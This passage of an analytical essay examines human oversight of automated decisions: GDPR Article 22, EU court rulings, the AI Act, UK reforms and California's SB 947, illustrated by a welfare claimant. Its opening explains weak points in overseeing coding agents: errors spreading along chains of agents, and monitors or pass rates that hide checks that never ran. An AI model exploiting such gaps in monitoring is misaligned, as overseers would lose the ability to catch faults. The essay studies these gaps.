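She had delegated the writing of the code and most of the technical review, but not the authority to make changes that mattered. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter limits on steps that nobody can undo. An agent may draft an email fairly freely, for instance, but should face tighter limits on sending it. They also warn about long chains in which one agent passes work to another. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the start can spread a long way before a person sees it. They want agents to notice when a request is ambiguous and ask a human to check.

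This kind of control depends on the evidence that reaches the person at each checkpoint. The woman could see whether a page worked but not whether a backup was usable, so she relied on automated monitors to check the backups. Several of them checked only that a step in making the backup had happened. One audit stopped running and nobody received a warning. The pass rate in another report was based only on checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 scheduled checks never run and 88 of the other 90 pass, the pass rate calculated this way is 98 per cent, although only 88 per cent of the scheduled checks have passed.

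She responded by having faults put in on purpose to see whether the right test would fail. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she explained. A welfare office could make the mistake she was guarding against if it reported that its officer agreed with 99 per cent of the refusals she reviewed, without mentioning how few the officer had reviewed.

Ferris and Bonilla studied one person and one platform, and relied partly on her own account. They do not claim that her methods reduced the number of faults or made the platform secure. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the one that wrote it, so they may have been prone to miss the same faults.

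Still, the person in this case kept a fairly robust power to override the agents. She could reject any plan or release and switch the agents off. But she could not have built the platform without them, so she could not take over the programming herself. A trained programmer would be better placed to do so, though perhaps not for long. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which people using coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less well, and lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the code without the agent.

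## How law has divided the work between control and dignity

Legislators can give claimants a right to have an officer review a refusal, and they can require the supplier and the office to give the officer training, authority and a way to stop the model. European data protection law relies mainly on the right to review, and the EU's AI Act mainly on the duties of oversight. Claimants have to know about the right and use it. The duties bind the supplier or the office even if no claimant complains, but they may not help any particular claimant. Under either approach, legislators can't make the officer good at catching mistakes, and they can do little to keep her in practice.

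European law considered both concerns from the start. In 1990 the European Commission proposed limits on fully automated decisions, which became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The Commission argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. In 1992 it added that officials might give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result and so abdicate their responsibility. The first reason resembles Waldron's argument for hearings, and the second resembles the argument that responsibility requires control.

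### The right in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, carried this rule over into Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated refusal of benefits that no person has reviewed is clearly such a decision.

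There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between her and the *controller*, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use her data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
- She has given explicit consent.

When a decision relies on the exception for contracts or the one for consent, the controller must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 lists no safeguards for the remaining exception, for decisions authorised by law, and leaves them to the authorising law. Most welfare offices would need this exception, because a claimant has no contract with the office and someone who needs the money can hardly consent freely. The article's most definite guarantees therefore cover bank customers but not most welfare claimants. One of the GDPR's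 recitals lists human intervention as a safeguard for every case, but recitals explain the regulation's aims and are not binding by themselves.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Using a model to decide disability benefits would require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The basic rule in Article 22 reflects the view that dignity requires a human decision-maker, but its exceptions are closer to the view that a machine's decision can be just if the person affected can challenge it. Article 22 somewhat resembles the right that Ober and Tasioulas propose, except that its exceptions depend on the controller's legal grounds rather than the type of decision.

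### When a score counts as the decision

The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole. One organisation can produce a score, another can have an employee act on it, and each can then say that it made no automated decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, it outlined how it calculated scores but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

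The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would owe the people being scored the protection of Article 22. It also held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so a controller can break it even if the person affected never invokes her right.

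This ruling fits the position that a party can be responsible without controlling each decision. SCHUFA could not stop a bank from lending to someone with a poor score, but it is responsible for the score because of how banks predictably use it.

It is harder to say how strongly someone has to draw on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. That is good evidence of reliance, but a careful officer who read every file would also agree with nearly all of the welfare model's decisions, because the model is usually right. A court would learn more from what she does when the model is wrong. If she confirms 95 of the 100 wrongful refusals each month, she is relying on the model, even if she believes she is using her own judgement.

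The Court's case involved two organisations, whereas here the model and the officer belong to the same office. The Court's reasoning probably still applies, since an office could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having someone merely sign off on the model's output. It might also have mattered in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where officials reviewed applications without knowing why each had received its score.

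### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the agency's automated assessment found her credit insufficient.

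The Court held that she could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

The welfare office could provide such an explanation fairly easily. Staff could add an employer's letter to a copy of the woman's file and run the model again. If it now grants the claim, they can tell her that the missing letter made the difference, which is roughly what Vredenburgh's right to explanation would give her. But changing one item at a time may miss the cause when several items matter together. An office that tries only a few changes may also give a misleading explanation.

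A supplier might object that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the controller must then show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not rule out disclosure whenever a trade secret is involved.

The Court treated the explanation as necessary for contesting a decision effectively. It therefore assumed that a machine's decision can be just if the person affected can learn the real grounds and dispute them. Susienka would require someone to have considered that person before the decision, but the ruling does not.

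### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The EU was still negotiating over the proposal in late October 2026 and had not yet amended the article. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would turn the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of circumstances in which they are allowed. AK Europa objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that this would abandon a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the proposal in much the same way.

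Both versions allow automated decisions on similar grounds, but the change in wording could affect how courts interpret the article. Courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they may read a list of permissions more generously. The change would also make it harder to maintain, as the Court did in the SCHUFA case, that the article prohibits such decisions in principle.

The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. At present, one can argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made it. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could make the decision would no longer prevent a company from automating it.

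EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, first removed the changes to Article 22. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), partly restored them. Its explanatory text still describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adopts the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports.

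The looser contract exception would matter a great deal to people who apply for loans or phone contracts, but little to the woman, whose office relies on a law rather than a contract.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using data. The main restriction is that decisions using sensitive data must still meet conditions similar to the old ones.

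In return, the same safeguards apply to every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This is in one way better for a welfare claimant than the text of the EU's Article 22, where the safeguards depend on which exception the office uses. The British rules come closest to the position that a machine's decision can be just, because they leave the decision to the machine and give a human a role afterwards, as an appeal does.

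The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict, for example, a person's finances or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. Such regulations could make the test clearer, or weaken it if a minister decided that a brief glance at the screen was enough.

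European data protection authorities had already set out a similar test in guidelines they adopted in 2018. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 through token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

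If the head of the welfare office has the officer confirm all 4,000 refusals each month and ignore the grants, the officer has two minutes and 24 seconds for each refusal. She has the authority to reverse a refusal, and she knows the benefit rules. But she can't consider all the relevant data in that time, so her involvement would probably fail the test in the guidelines. It could also fail if she had half an hour for each refusal but saw only the line "income evidence incomplete", because she would have nothing else to consider.

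### The duty of oversight in the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern *high-risk* systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The welfare model is therefore high-risk even if the officer makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

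- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 separately requires the *deployer*, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the welfare office, the supplier has to build the override and the head has to appoint someone able to use it.

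These duties assume that responsibility requires retained control. Like meaningful human control, they require somebody who understands the system and can change what it does. But Article 14 covers what the overseer is *able* to do, so an officer could have every power on the list and still never open the woman's file. The article also does not guarantee the power to reclaim decisions, because it lets the head halt the model but does not require him to keep the 31 caseworkers who could take over. It also does not specify which individual must answer if oversight fails.

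In one case the Act does require people to check a decision before it takes effect. If a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions, for instance for police where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The rule might have helped the man Detroit police arrested after a false match, although two people who both trust the system may make the same mistake.

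Article 14 is harder to apply to AI agents because they take many small steps. Baum and colleagues say anticipatory oversight arguably satisfies the article. This is a reasonable reading of its purpose, but no court has tested it.

The duties do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for systems like the welfare model in August 2026, but the AI part of the Omnibus postponed it. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* says that part was adopted on 29 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so an office that installed its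 model early may have until then.

### California and the firing of workers

In September 2026 California passed a law that combines elements of both methods, though only for employees. Supporters call it the No Robo Bosses Act. In a press release from the California State Senate, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's federation of labour unions, said it would protect "the dignity of work".

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employee must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on the system,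 with contact details for a person who can provide more information. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

The requirement to provide contact details is small, but it comes closer than any of the European rules to what Kiener wants, because it gives the employee a person to ask. That person need not have corroborated the decision or have any power to change it.

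The ban on relying solely on a machine suggests the view that dignity requires a human decision-maker. The duty to corroborate is more about accuracy and control. The reviewer may use the same data that the system used, which could make her check rather weak. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a man because his scanner recorded no activity for three afternoons. If the reviewer looks only at the scanner's log, she will confirm that it recorded nothing. She would have to speak to his supervisor to learn that the scanner was broken. The law allows her to use witness interviews and personnel files, but it does not require her to.

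The law is also narrower than its name suggests. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that a bill vetoed in 2025 would have covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring, and protected independent contractors. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed a provision letting workers sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now responsible for enforcing the law.

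The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes half an hour and costs the employer $30, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below six per cent, leaving aside damages and legal fees. One provision does help enforcement. Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

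State and local government bodies count as employers under the law. If the welfare office were in California, the law would protect the officer from being fired based on a productivity score, but it would not help the woman whose claim the model refused.

### What the refused claimant can demand

Suppose instead that the office is in Germany, where both the GDPR and the AI Act apply. German social law allows an authority to fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the claimant has supplied that the automatic procedure would miss. The woman's statement that she is self-employed seems to be such a fact, so she has a good argument that the office broke this rule.

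| What she can demand | From whom | Basis | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of the refusal | The office, then a social court | German social law | Now, if she objects within a month |
| An explanation of how the model used her data | The office | GDPR, as read in the Austrian case | Now, if the decision was solely automated |
| An investigation | The data protection authority | GDPR | Now |
| Compensation for damage caused by a breach | The office | GDPR | Now |
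| Notice that the office used a high-risk system | The office | AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027 |
| An explanation of the system's role in the decision | The office | AI Act, Article 86 | Probably from December 2027 |

Her objection to the refusal is likely to help her most, because it can get her the benefit and the arrears. She would have the same right to object if a caseworker, not an AI system, had refused her. The explanation would help her write a better objection, but the office has a month to reply to her request for it and can sometimes extend this, so she may have to object before she knows what went wrong.

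She can demand very little from the supplier, which owes its duties under Article 14 mainly to the authorities that enforce the Act, although she can complain to them. Every demand in the table about the refusal itself goes to the office as a body, so she still has no named person who must answer her.

Suppose the officer had clicked "confirm" on the refusal after two minutes. If a court accepted this as real involvement, the decision would no longer be solely automated. The woman would lose the protection of Article 22 and her guaranteed right to an explanation under the GDPR, although the click did nothing for her. An office therefore has a reason to add a nominal reviewer, and a claimant who says the review was only a token has to argue about working practices she cannot see.

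The click would have no such effect under the AI Act. The model would still be high-risk, and Article 86 covers decisions made *on the basis of* its output, whether or not a person was involved. That seems the better approach. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) observes that fully and partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination, because people may follow a computer's advice in order to reduce their own responsibility. The click would also not affect the woman's objection under German social law, and if a careful person dealt with it, she would get the attention that the officer had no time to give.

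### Where the evidence on enforcement is missing

There is some evidence that authorities enforce Article 22 and related rules. A 2022 report by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gathered more than 70 court rulings and regulators' documents on automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated refusals to customers who asked about them. But reported cases can't show how many people had a good complaint and never made it.

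Zuiderveen Borgesius gives reasons to think that many never do. A customer refused a loan online cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate number of women. Under European law on indirect discrimination, she would need evidence of such a pattern, and the bank could still offer an objective justification. Similarly, the self-employed woman cannot tell from her own file that the model makes far more mistakes about people like her. Even if she had the figures, she would probably have to show that the pattern disadvantages a protected group, such as people of a particular ethnic origin.

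Penalties are also weaker against public bodies. The GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine its public bodies, and German law generally rules out such fines. A German data protection authority could order the office to change its practice, but could not fine it the way Hamburg's authority fined the company.

The oversight duties have no track record yet, because neither Article 14 nor the Californian law applies yet to the decisions it covers. The British safeguards have been in force only since February 2026. None of these laws requires an organisation to publish how often its reviewers change a machine's decision, or how long they spend on each. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether an office that offers human intervention is correcting its mistakes or merely confirming them.
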